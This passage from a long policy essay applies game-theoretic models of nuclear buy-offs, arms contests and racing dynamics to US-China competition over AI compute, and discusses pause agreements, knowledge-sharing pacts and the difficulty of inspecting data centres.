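The late deal has to be more generous, even though a harsher threat backs it. A state that expects such a deal will refuse an early one and keep working. In Coe's version, it might even start a programme mainly to get a deal in return for stopping. The watching state could in principle deter this by punishing any state that breaks an early deal, but after a breach both states would prefer a new deal to a war. Coe suggests that the United States might punish a state that cheated anyway, to protect its deals with other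 countries.

Bas and Coe found support for their predictions in the history of deals over nuclear programmes. But that history contains few programmes, and testing predictions about the timing of deals requires judging how close each programme seemed to success.

### North Korea, Libya and Iran

The Agreed Framework of 1994 looks like a late deal, since the United States had been prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for a promise of fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but the fuel often came late and the reactors fell years behind schedule. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Spaniel's basic model leaves out secret weapons programmes, so it cannot explain this failure, but Coe's condition can,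 if North Korea thought it was unlikely to be caught.

Libya gave up a rudimentary nuclear programme in 2003, and the United States lifted sanctions and restored relations. Duck of Minerva counts this as a success, and it fits Bas and Coe's account of early deals. The case also shows a danger for the state that disarms. In Spaniel's model, the payments continue because the state receiving them could still build weapons, but Libya shipped its equipment abroad and lost most of that leverage. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The intervention was prompted by an uprising, not a dispute over nuclear weapons, but North Korea's government said publicly that it proved disarming had been a mistake.

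Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. It reached 60 per cent enrichment in 2021, four years before the Israeli and American attacks.

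Iran's response is roughly what Spaniel's model predicts when concessions stop, although Iran moved closer to a weapon without building one. The American decision is harder to explain, because a watching state in the model loses by ending a deal that works. The Trump administration may have thought that pressure would win better terms, or that the deal did too little, since some of its limits were due to expire and it did not cover missiles. But Spaniel's model treats the watching state as a single actor with fixed aims, and American policy changed with the president. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that states which restrain their programmes must receive the promised benefits, and recommended that presidents consult Congress more closely on such deals to make this more likely.

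### Whether payment encourages imitators

Concessions to one state may encourage others to start programmes. This does not happen in Spaniel's basic model, because a state that is able to build a bomb receives concessions without starting a programme. Real governments can't be sure which states have that ability, so a state might have to start a programme to prove that it does. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, it would do better still by getting close to success.

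History gives some reason to doubt that this effect is large. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Spaniel counts several successful or attempted buy-offs in that period, including South Korea, Australia, Egypt and the former Soviet republics, without the rush of imitators that the objection implies. But alliances and sanctions also kept the number of nuclear powers down, and nobody knows how many states began research in the hope of being paid to stop.

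A watching state can avoid rewarding late starters by offering the same benefits to every state that abstains. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 takes a similar approach with civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) cites studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also finds that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, so the effect of offering benefits to every abstaining state is unclear.

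### What restraint in AI would save

Spaniel's model is hard to apply to AI mainly because companies expect to profit from building it. Suppose that in the example building earned the investing state 1 instead of costing it 2. The watching state would have to pay it 0.71 per period not to build. That is more than the investing state could get by using its new power, so the watching state would do better to let it build. A deal would have to prevent some other loss, such as a war or harm from AI that its developers failed to control. If each state also expected to lose 1.5 from accidents, the payment would fall to 0.54. The watching state would then get 4.6 from a deal, compared with 2.8 without one.

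Neither state would have to pay the other to pause if the danger seemed great enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards AI far beyond human ability or to pause. If the harm from losing control of the AI would exceed the benefit of winning, a state may pause out of self-interest, just as it may forgo a bomb that costs more to build than it is worth. Such a pause depends on governments believing that the danger is real.

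*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a joint pause that the United States and China could support without either paying the other, because both avoid the risks and costs of development. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from pausing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats can catch up faster, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The example assumes a 75 per cent chance that unrestrained development ends in catastrophe, and Gan does not present these figures as estimates.

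*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. The plan would require the United States and China to pause for five years. Gan's example suggests that such a pause would need cheaper monitoring or other terms that make cheating less attractive.

If one state had to pay the other not to build, it isn't obvious which would pay. In the nuclear deals, a much stronger state paid a weaker one. In AI, the United States and China are each investing while watching the other invest, and the leader has the most to lose by stopping. China would have to offer the United States a great deal to make up for the profits and power it would expect to lose. The United States could pay China to stay behind, but American firms own much of what it could offer, including chips and models, so the government would have to compensate or compel those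 firms.

The concession that officials have discussed most is access to advanced chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, China sent foreign policy experts to talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, hoping to get export controls lifted, while the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The think tank argues that the United States should reject any exchange of "chips for safety". Chips are the main input for the AI that China would be promising to restrain, a problem that nuclear deals mostly didn't have. Each shipment would make it easier for China to break the deal, so the United States would have to concede more to keep China in it.

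Chips may also be losing their value as an inducement. Chip controls were absent from the summit between Xi and Trump in May 2026, partly because China had made progress towards producing its own chips, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). The United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms just before the meeting to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to The Next Web. The summit ended without a signed agreement on AI, and none of the chips had been shipped.

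### Sharing discoveries with a state that is behind

The leading state could offer its rival knowledge instead of money or chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states can fund AI research in each period. Every discovery brings immediate benefits and has some chance of leading to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives whoever makes it a lasting advantage. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states.

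Under their pact, the lagging state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older, tested discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets new technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents.

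The pact can fail if the laggard is too close or too far behind. In one example, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4, and the pact works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees little danger of losing and stops sharing. If the loser would lose 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at any gap, because the leader fears defeat too little to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, though only for some values of the other terms. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thinks serious talks with China are possible because of the American lead. In this model, a larger lead makes China more willing to accept a pact but gives the United States less reason to offer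 one.

Sharing knowledge can succeed where cash payments fail. If the leader paid the laggard in cash, the gap would widen until the laggard had no hope of catching up, and the leader would then stop paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would start racing before it fell that far behind. The leader would foresee that too, so the deal would fail from the start. Sharing discoveries avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. In other cases only cash works, because the leader becomes safer as its lead grows. The pact can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, since a secret programme is expensive and an accident might expose it.

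Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the NPT. When the United States and the Soviet Union proposed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, states without them objected that the treaty would make a two-class system permanent. Several of these states could have built a bomb within about a decade, and they insisted on guaranteed access to civilian technology. The two superpowers revised the text from 1967 to include it. Swango disputes this reading and argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping treaty members when it signed, and that it also helped some non-members. The comparison is also imperfect because the superpowers already had the bomb, whereas a laggard in AI would be helping its rival to make the breakthrough first.

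*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a leader may give away technology when that serves its own interests, for example a method that stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval. The leader would gain from sharing such a method even without a pact, so it could not credibly threaten to withhold it, and a rival would have no reason to accept restraint in exchange.

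Once the leader has transformative AI, the laggard can no longer threaten to resume the race. Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard keeps the benefits of what it has already received, but nothing would make the leader honour any further promise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives an example of the same problem, in which China wins after promising to let Western states build their own systems. Enforcing such a promise would require technical safeguards inside the winner's AI and outside oversight of its development. Plan A would face this problem too, because it aims to distribute the benefits of AI.

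A laggard can therefore count only on what it receives before the breakthrough, so it would want the pact to last a long time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues, in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, that superintelligence may be only a few years away. If he is right, a leader that made a pact now would have little time to share enough to compensate the laggard for losing the race.

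## Arms spending as a contest, and what it implies for compute

In most of the models discussed so far, only one state can invest, and its rival decides whether to attack it, pay it or let it go ahead. The United States and China are both building compute, and each can respond to the other's spending with more of its own. In contest models, which describe this kind of rivalry, each side's share of a prize depends on how much it spends relative to the other, and neither gets its money back if it loses.

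### Guns versus butter

A state that buys weapons has less to spend on everything else. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between arms and other goods, and whether to attack. In the model, arms are valuable only because they improve a state's chances in war, and therefore its bargaining power in peace. Powell found conditions under which neither state attacks, but both must still spend on arms because an unarmed state would be an easy target.

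The cost of deterring an attack can exceed the cost of a war, as Eisenhower feared in 1953. Suppose two equal states each have an income of 100 per year. A war would permanently destroy a quarter of their combined income, and the winner would take the remaining 150 and no longer need to arm. Each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth an average of 75 per year to each. If each can deter the other by spending 20 per year, peace leaves each with 80 and neither attacks. If deterrence costs each 30 per year, peace leaves each with 70, and both would rather fight.

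In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) describes how this burden can be self-reinforcing. The more a state spends on deterrence, the less it gains from peace and the more attractive an attack becomes. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. In Fearon's model, arms also help a state get its way in disputes short of war. Both states could save money by agreeing to arm less, but if they cut too far, one of them would prefer to attack. States would waste money on arms even if they understood each other's aims perfectly.

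### How much each side spends

The simplest contest models leave out the decision to attack and ask only how much each side spends. Let the two sides spend x and y on a prize worth V. The first side's chance of winning is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

where m measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative spending. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, trace the version with m = 1 to the economist Gordon Tullock. The first side's expected gain is V times this chance, minus x. It increases its spending until one more unit would add exactly one unit to the prize it can expect:

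mVxᵐ⁻¹yᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)² = 1

If both sides value the prize equally, they spend the same amount. Setting y equal to x reduces the left side to mV/(4x), so each side spends mV/4. The table uses a prize of 100.

| m | Spending by each side | Expected gain for each side, after spending | Chance of winning for a side that spends 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 52% |
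| 2 | 50 | 0 | 55% |
| 10 | no stable level | – | 72% |
| 50 | no stable level | – | 99% |

At m = 2, the two sides together spend the whole value of the prize. Above that, each side's spending under the formula would exceed half the prize. An even chance of winning is worth only half the prize, so either side would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spent nothing, the other could win by spending almost nothing, so no fixed level of spending is stable. As m rises, spending uses up the whole prize long before a small lead guarantees victory. At m = 2, a side that outspends its rival by 10 per cent still wins only 55 per cent of the time.

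The side with less at stake spends less. If m is 1 and the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, the first side spends 22.2 and the second spends 11.1, so the first wins two thirds of the time.

A state sometimes does best to spend less when its rival spends more. With m at 1, its best response to spending of y is √(Vy) − y. For a prize of 100, it should spend 21 if its rival spends 9, and 25 if its rival spends 25. If the rival spends 64, it should cut back to 16, and if the rival spends 100, it should spend nothing. A large technical lead also reduces spending on both sides. If each unit one side spends is four times as effective as its rival's, both spend 16 instead of 25. If it is nine times as effective, both spend 9. The model therefore predicts the heaviest spending when the two sides are closely matched.

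Both sides would gain from a limit. If each spent 12.5 instead of 25, their chances of winning would stay the same, and each could expect to gain 37.5 instead of 25. But if one side kept to the limit, the other could raise its expected gain to 41.8 by spending about 23. An agreement therefore needs some way to detect cheating and respond to it.

Adding the danger of attack to a contest model can change its results. In the simple contest, if both sides value the prize at 50 and one then comes to value it at 100, the other cuts its spending from 12.5 to 11.1. But Fearon finds that a state tends to arm more when its rival comes to value territory more, because the rival then has more reason to attack.

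### Whether seeing a rival's arms keeps the peace

Baliga and Sjöström describe a poor country, North, and a rich one, South. Each decides how much to arm, and both see the result. South then offers North a payment, and North accepts it or fights. Suppose North has resources of 10 and South has 80. North would lose 5 by fighting, and South would lose so much that it would never start a war. North puts all 10 into arms, and South puts in 20. North would win a war one time in three, so South pays it 15 to keep the peace. There is no war, but the two countries have spent a third of their combined resources on arms.

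Hidden resolve can lead to war in the same model, even though each country still sees the other's arms. Suppose only North knows whether it would fight. If South thinks North probably would, South pays. If South thinks North probably would not, a North that is unwilling to fight sometimes arms as a bluff, and South sometimes refuses to pay. War follows if South refuses and North is not bluffing.

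In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) find another route to war in a model where states choose how much to arm and then whether to fight. Unless war is very cheap or very costly, no single level of arms is stable. A state would arm heavily and attack if it were sure its rival was weak, but would save its money if it were sure its rival posed no threat. States therefore vary unpredictably between "dove", "hawk" and "deterrent" levels of arms, and wars break out between states that have armed unequally. Wars are rarer when arms have more effect on who wins. Peace also becomes more likely as states become more able to negotiate a credible settlement, which helps explain why this result differs from the one in which South can always buy peace.

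Uncertainty about what a rival will do can also weaken deterrence. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find that weapons always deter when states have complete information. When each state is unsure how the other will act, more weapons can make peace easier or harder to keep, and unequal strength can help preserve it. If states cannot see each other's arms at all, they also face the danger in Debs and Monteiro's model that one state will attack another that never armed.

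These results suggest that visibility alone would not end a race to spend on compute. In several of the models, states keep buying arms even when they can clearly see each other's. Visibility matters more for whether the rivalry ends in war and whether the two sides could enforce a limit.

### When a small lead decides the contest

Nobody has measured m for AI. It would be low if extra compute brought only modest improvements that a rival could soon copy, and high if the first state to cross some threshold gained lasting control. But the formula describes a single round, and compute accumulates over years, so the importance of a small lead also depends on whether it grows or shrinks.

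A state's lead tends to fade when its rivals match its arms spending. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, points out that a state can offset part of a rival's growth by moving resources from consumption to arms. A sudden gain in resources may therefore bring a much smaller gain in power.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models how an AI lead could grow. Two blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI further. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and catches up in using them. Suppose that, without the two feedbacks, leads in quality and in use would each shrink by about 20 per cent per year. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the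 product of the feedbacks' strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each feedback has a strength of 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each has a strength of 0.3, the product is 0.09 and even a tiny lead keeps growing.

When hardware is scarce, a leader can also extend its lead by spending its higher earnings on more hardware and using that hardware to improve its AI. A lead can grow without either loop if better AI directly speeds up AI research.

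Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about 20 per cent of them. The leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of its initial advantage and how quickly investment responded. AI sped up its own improvement in 96 per cent of those extreme cases. A longer initial advantage made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the follower caught up.

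These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma let the growth of a quality lead range from −0.30 to 0.50, so quality leads reinforce themselves in about five eighths of the simulations by assumption. Sytsma acknowledges that the strength of the other two feedbacks has no empirical basis. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that its developers keep control of it. The model's conditions for a growing lead are more useful than its percentages, because they depend on feedbacks that researchers could try to measure.

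The model also gives a follower a reason to act early. Sytsma simulated followers that waited until the leader was five times richer and then strictly limited the leader's access to chips and ability to expand. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one if AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in only 12 per cent if it did. Intervening earlier usually worked better. But the simulations leave out retaliation by the leader, and the follower may not control anything the leader needs. With the American restrictions on chip exports, it is the leader that limits the follower.

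The actors in Sytsma's model do not choose how much to spend, so the model cannot predict whether a follower would match the leader or give up. The contest model suggests that if leads grow, a follower has the strongest reason to match its rival at the start, while the race is close, and may give up once the gap is wide.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Winning an AI race may bring a danger that the loser shares. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two states that each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Investors usually do well to wait when uncertainty is high, and Tan asks why states would not do the same.

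Suppose two states can each deploy an AI at a cost of 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that the AI stays under control, in which case the first state to deploy wins a prize worth 100. Otherwise, each state loses 500. The first state's expected payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. The other's is −100, because it shares the danger and wins nothing. Each state therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this choice, since it lowers both payoffs equally. With these numbers, the states race for any prize worth more than 12.5, even though deploying is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 137.5.

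Tan concludes that a small AI disaster would not stop the race merely by convincing states that a large one would be terrible, and could even speed it up. If a state believes that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 70 per cent, going first spares it an expected loss of 50. This benefit grows as the state comes to see a catastrophe as worse.

Sharing the prize would slow the race. If the second state were sure of a quarter of it, the value at which racing begins would double to 25. If the two split it equally, neither would want to go first, because the first state alone pays for deployment. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after gaining the advantage, and Stafford and Trager's pact doesn't solve that commitment problem either. Tan also suggests making the first state liable for a catastrophe. In the example, the extra penalty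 would have to exceed 350, and no court could impose it on a government.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that a state's restraint does not reduce the danger. A state that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. If it expected its rival to wait too, it would compare −30 from deploying with zero from waiting, and hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two states in which the winner may lose control of its AI, harming both. A state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whereas a state that pauses develops AI more slowly but safely. The paper's equations give two thresholds when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a great deal. If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both states race. If it would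 be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

Pausing becomes easier when small differences matter less. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with the simple contest, in which a lower m reduces spending.

An unequal race can produce restraint on one side only. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. If a catastrophe would be between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard needs the extra speed. This reverses the pattern in the simple contest, where a state far enough behind stops spending. But the states in this model decide only once, so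 the leader cannot resume racing if it sees the laggard catching up.

### When the guns pay for themselves

Spending on weapons earns no civilian income, but a data centre can serve both customers and an army. Suppose half of all spending on compute comes back as civilian profit. Each unit spent then has a net cost of half a unit, so in a contest over a prize of 100 with m at 1, each side spends 50 instead of 25. If 80 per cent comes back, each side spends 125. In both cases each side's net cost is 25, the same as with no return. If compute pays for itself entirely, firms build it even without a rival, and the contest no longer explains how much they spend. Heavy investment by firms is therefore weak evidence that two states are racing for power.

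As in the model of repeated arming, profit removes the motive to fight over the cost of arms. It also removes a poor state's advantage in the contest. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, North puts everything into arms because it is poor at producing anything else, and it starts with 10 and ends up with 15. If compute produces both wealth and power, a rich state does not have to choose between them and can spend its profits on more of both. In Sytsma's model, this reinvestment widens the gap.

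When building is profitable, something other than its cost has to restrain it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits rise with their own AI capabilities and fall with their rival's. In the model, development costs nothing, and safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or slow down so that AI advances only as fast as safety research.

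Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it alone develops at full speed, and at a rate of 1 when both it and its rival do. Safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm that paces itself develops only that fast. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate, measured in the same units. Below 0.5, racing is more profitable than pacing even when both firms race, so they cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 1, mutual racing is unstable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

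Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up, after which the two advance together. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader does not wait, because a long pause would forgo too much profit while the danger continued. A race can therefore reach a point where neither firm is willing to stop, even though both would earlier have agreed to pace themselves.

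Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that keeps a new model secret can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, with a disaster rate between 0.5 and 1 in the example, pacing may last only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. If the disaster rate is above 1, pacing can last however long the delay is, because neither firm wants to race even when its rival can't see it.

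Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. States would probably lose more than firms when a rival advances, because they would lose security as well as profit. In the example, a larger loss from the rival's progress lowers the disaster rate at which pacing becomes possible but does not change the rate up to which mutual racing is stable. If profits grew at a rate of only 0.5 when both sides raced, the first cutoff would fall to 0.25 and the second would stay at 1. More intense rivalry would then make a joint slowdown worth more to both states without making either more willing to slow down alone.

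## How far frontier AI investment resembles a nuclear weapons programme

Most of the theory about chosen power shifts comes from the study of nuclear programmes. A frontier AI build-up resembles a nuclear programme in that it takes years, costs a great deal and depends on equipment that few suppliers can make. But the models also assume that building is a net cost, that it ends in a recognisable weapon, and that the builder is weak enough to attack. These assumptions fit Iraq and Syria, but several are doubtful for AI. Dropping them does not always make war more likely.

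### The size of the build-up

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a note from the research group Epoch AI. The total power of all AI chips has grown faster, at about 3.3 times per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Because new sales add to that total, its growth will slow towards 2.5 times per year if sales keep growing at that rate. Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times while computing power grew 2.6 times.

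Private companies pay for most frontier AI investment. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest sites, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect the campus to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far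 behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Chinese companies can use more compute than China holds because they also rent data centres abroad. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), this rented capacity is equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Some chips also reach China illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

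### An investment that pays for itself

In Debs and Monteiro's model, building a new capability costs a state k, which is wasted if a rival detects the programme and attacks. The risk of this loss deters the state, which holds back if (1 − p)B ≤ k, where p is the probability of detection and B is its gain from the capability. Frontier AI may have no net cost, because customers pay for it. Debs and Monteiro wrote about weapons, which earn no revenue, so the results for profitable investment extend their model and are not ones they derived.

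Suppose the investing state earns back some of its spending and keeps that income even if its rival attacks. Then k is its spending minus that income. The table uses the earlier example, in which B is 0.30, a preventive war costs 0.10 and building costs 0.06 before any income.

| Share of spending earned back | Net cost k | Detection needed for peace | Chance of war if detection is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
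| 0% | 0.06 | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 0.006 | 98% | 97% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| More than 100% | below 0 | no level is enough | 100% |

When k is zero, the condition fails at any detection probability short of certainty. When k is negative, the state always builds, even if detection is certain, because it does better by building and being attacked than by not building. Its rival knows this, so whatever its intelligence agencies report, it attacks if B exceeds c, the cost of a preventive war, and gives way otherwise. The shift then behaves like an exogenous one, although a government could have prevented it.

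The result changes if an attack would destroy the income. Suppose sales would bring in 0.10 without an attack. A state caught investing now loses everything it spent, so a state will not invest if (1 − p)(0.30 + 0.10) ≤ 0.06, which means a detection probability, p, of at least 85 per cent. But the watching state also loses more by attacking. In the model, it could have claimed that income for itself in a settlement, so it loses 0.20 by attacking instead of 0.10. If the income were above 0.20, it would lose more by attacking than the 0.30 it saved, and its threat would not be credible.

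AI probably falls between these two cases. A strike on a data centre would end the income from that building, but the developer could keep its staff, customers and copies of its models, and rent computing power elsewhere.

A threat could still deter spending beyond what the market supports, but the first additions beyond that point are nearly as hard to deter as profitable investment. Firms tend to expand until the next data centre would barely break even, so building slightly more has almost no net cost. Heavy spending doesn't prove that profits will follow. If they don't, k becomes positive again, and firms will cut back without any threat from abroad.

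Profits also raise the amount a rival would have to pay to stop the investment, to the point where it would rather let the investment go ahead. Because the profits go to firms, the investor may not consider the danger of war. A firm builds if it expects customers to cover the cost, and a foreign threat affects that decision only if the firm's own government passes the threat on through a law or an order.

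### Telling military from civilian use

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and a weapons programme can look much like a power programme until the last steps, yet states agreed to inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why by separating two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions develop separately, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and tends to be higher for cheap technologies with many uses.

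An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring exposes more when integration is high. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed models also learns how the country makes its other drones. This creates a transparency-security trade-off, because the information that proves compliance can also help the monitoring state attack or outcompete the monitored one.

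Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and class nuclear technology as one whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but which is little integrated into the rest of the military and the economy. Inspectors at a reactor learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept intrusive visits. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they also saw that inspections would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. Ships are the opposite case. Navies and merchants both use them widely, but heavy guns and armour set a battleship apart, so the naval powers could check compliance with the Washington Treaty without sending inspectors.

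In the 1970s, satellites and spacecraft became widely used, and military ones became hard to tell from civilian ones. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration thought the inspections a ban required would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of wide use and difficulty in telling military from civilian technology a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it. Signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and an inspector who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products.

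Their forecast for AI rests more on the theory than on the data. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and they left out technologies that merely support or improve weapons, which would exclude much of AI. They also note that states often have little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies, so the lack of treaties on them is weak evidence about inspections. A technology's position can also change. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

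In Debs and Monteiro's model, clear evidence of an investment is also clear evidence of arming. A data centre is not clear evidence of arming, because a state with purely commercial aims would build one too. The probability of detecting a military AI programme can therefore be low even if satellites photograph every building. This weakens deterrence and makes attacks based on suspicion more likely, if the watching state would be willing to attack at all.

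If very capable AI shifts power whatever its owner intends, a data centre's purpose may not matter. A rival would then find the threat easier to detect, but a limit would be harder to agree on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let states keep their reactors while they gave up the bomb, and no such bargain is possible if the civilian AI system itself shifts power. Limiting an agreement to the most capable systems seems a better answer to Vaynman and Volpe. AI is widespread, but few sites can train those systems, so these sites are closer to the nuclear case. Inspecting them would still put valuable trade secrets at risk.

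### Progress without a test explosion

In Bas and Coe's model, a programme has a last stage, and everyone learns when it succeeds. In AI, even people with inside access can disagree about whether a system has passed an important threshold. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

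A foreign government would have far less information, so it could hardly plan to attack at such a threshold. Small advances also give it less reason to attack at any given moment. In the example, a gain of 0.30 exceeds the 0.10 lost by fighting a preventive war, but a single gain of 0.03 does not, even if nine more will follow. A state that looks only one step ahead will therefore tolerate every step, though one that expects the whole series may still fight, as in the model of repeated arming.

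Nuclear weapons programmes can also shift power gradually. Iran stayed close to weapons-grade enrichment for years, and a first test does not give a state a secure arsenal. AI progress, meanwhile, may speed up enough to shift power suddenly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record and higher than the earlier trend implied. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

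### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the Horinger campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computing equipment. The images also showed that builders had demolished villages to make room for it. They showed less about what the campus is for, so Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's own documents to infer that much of it serves large AI models.

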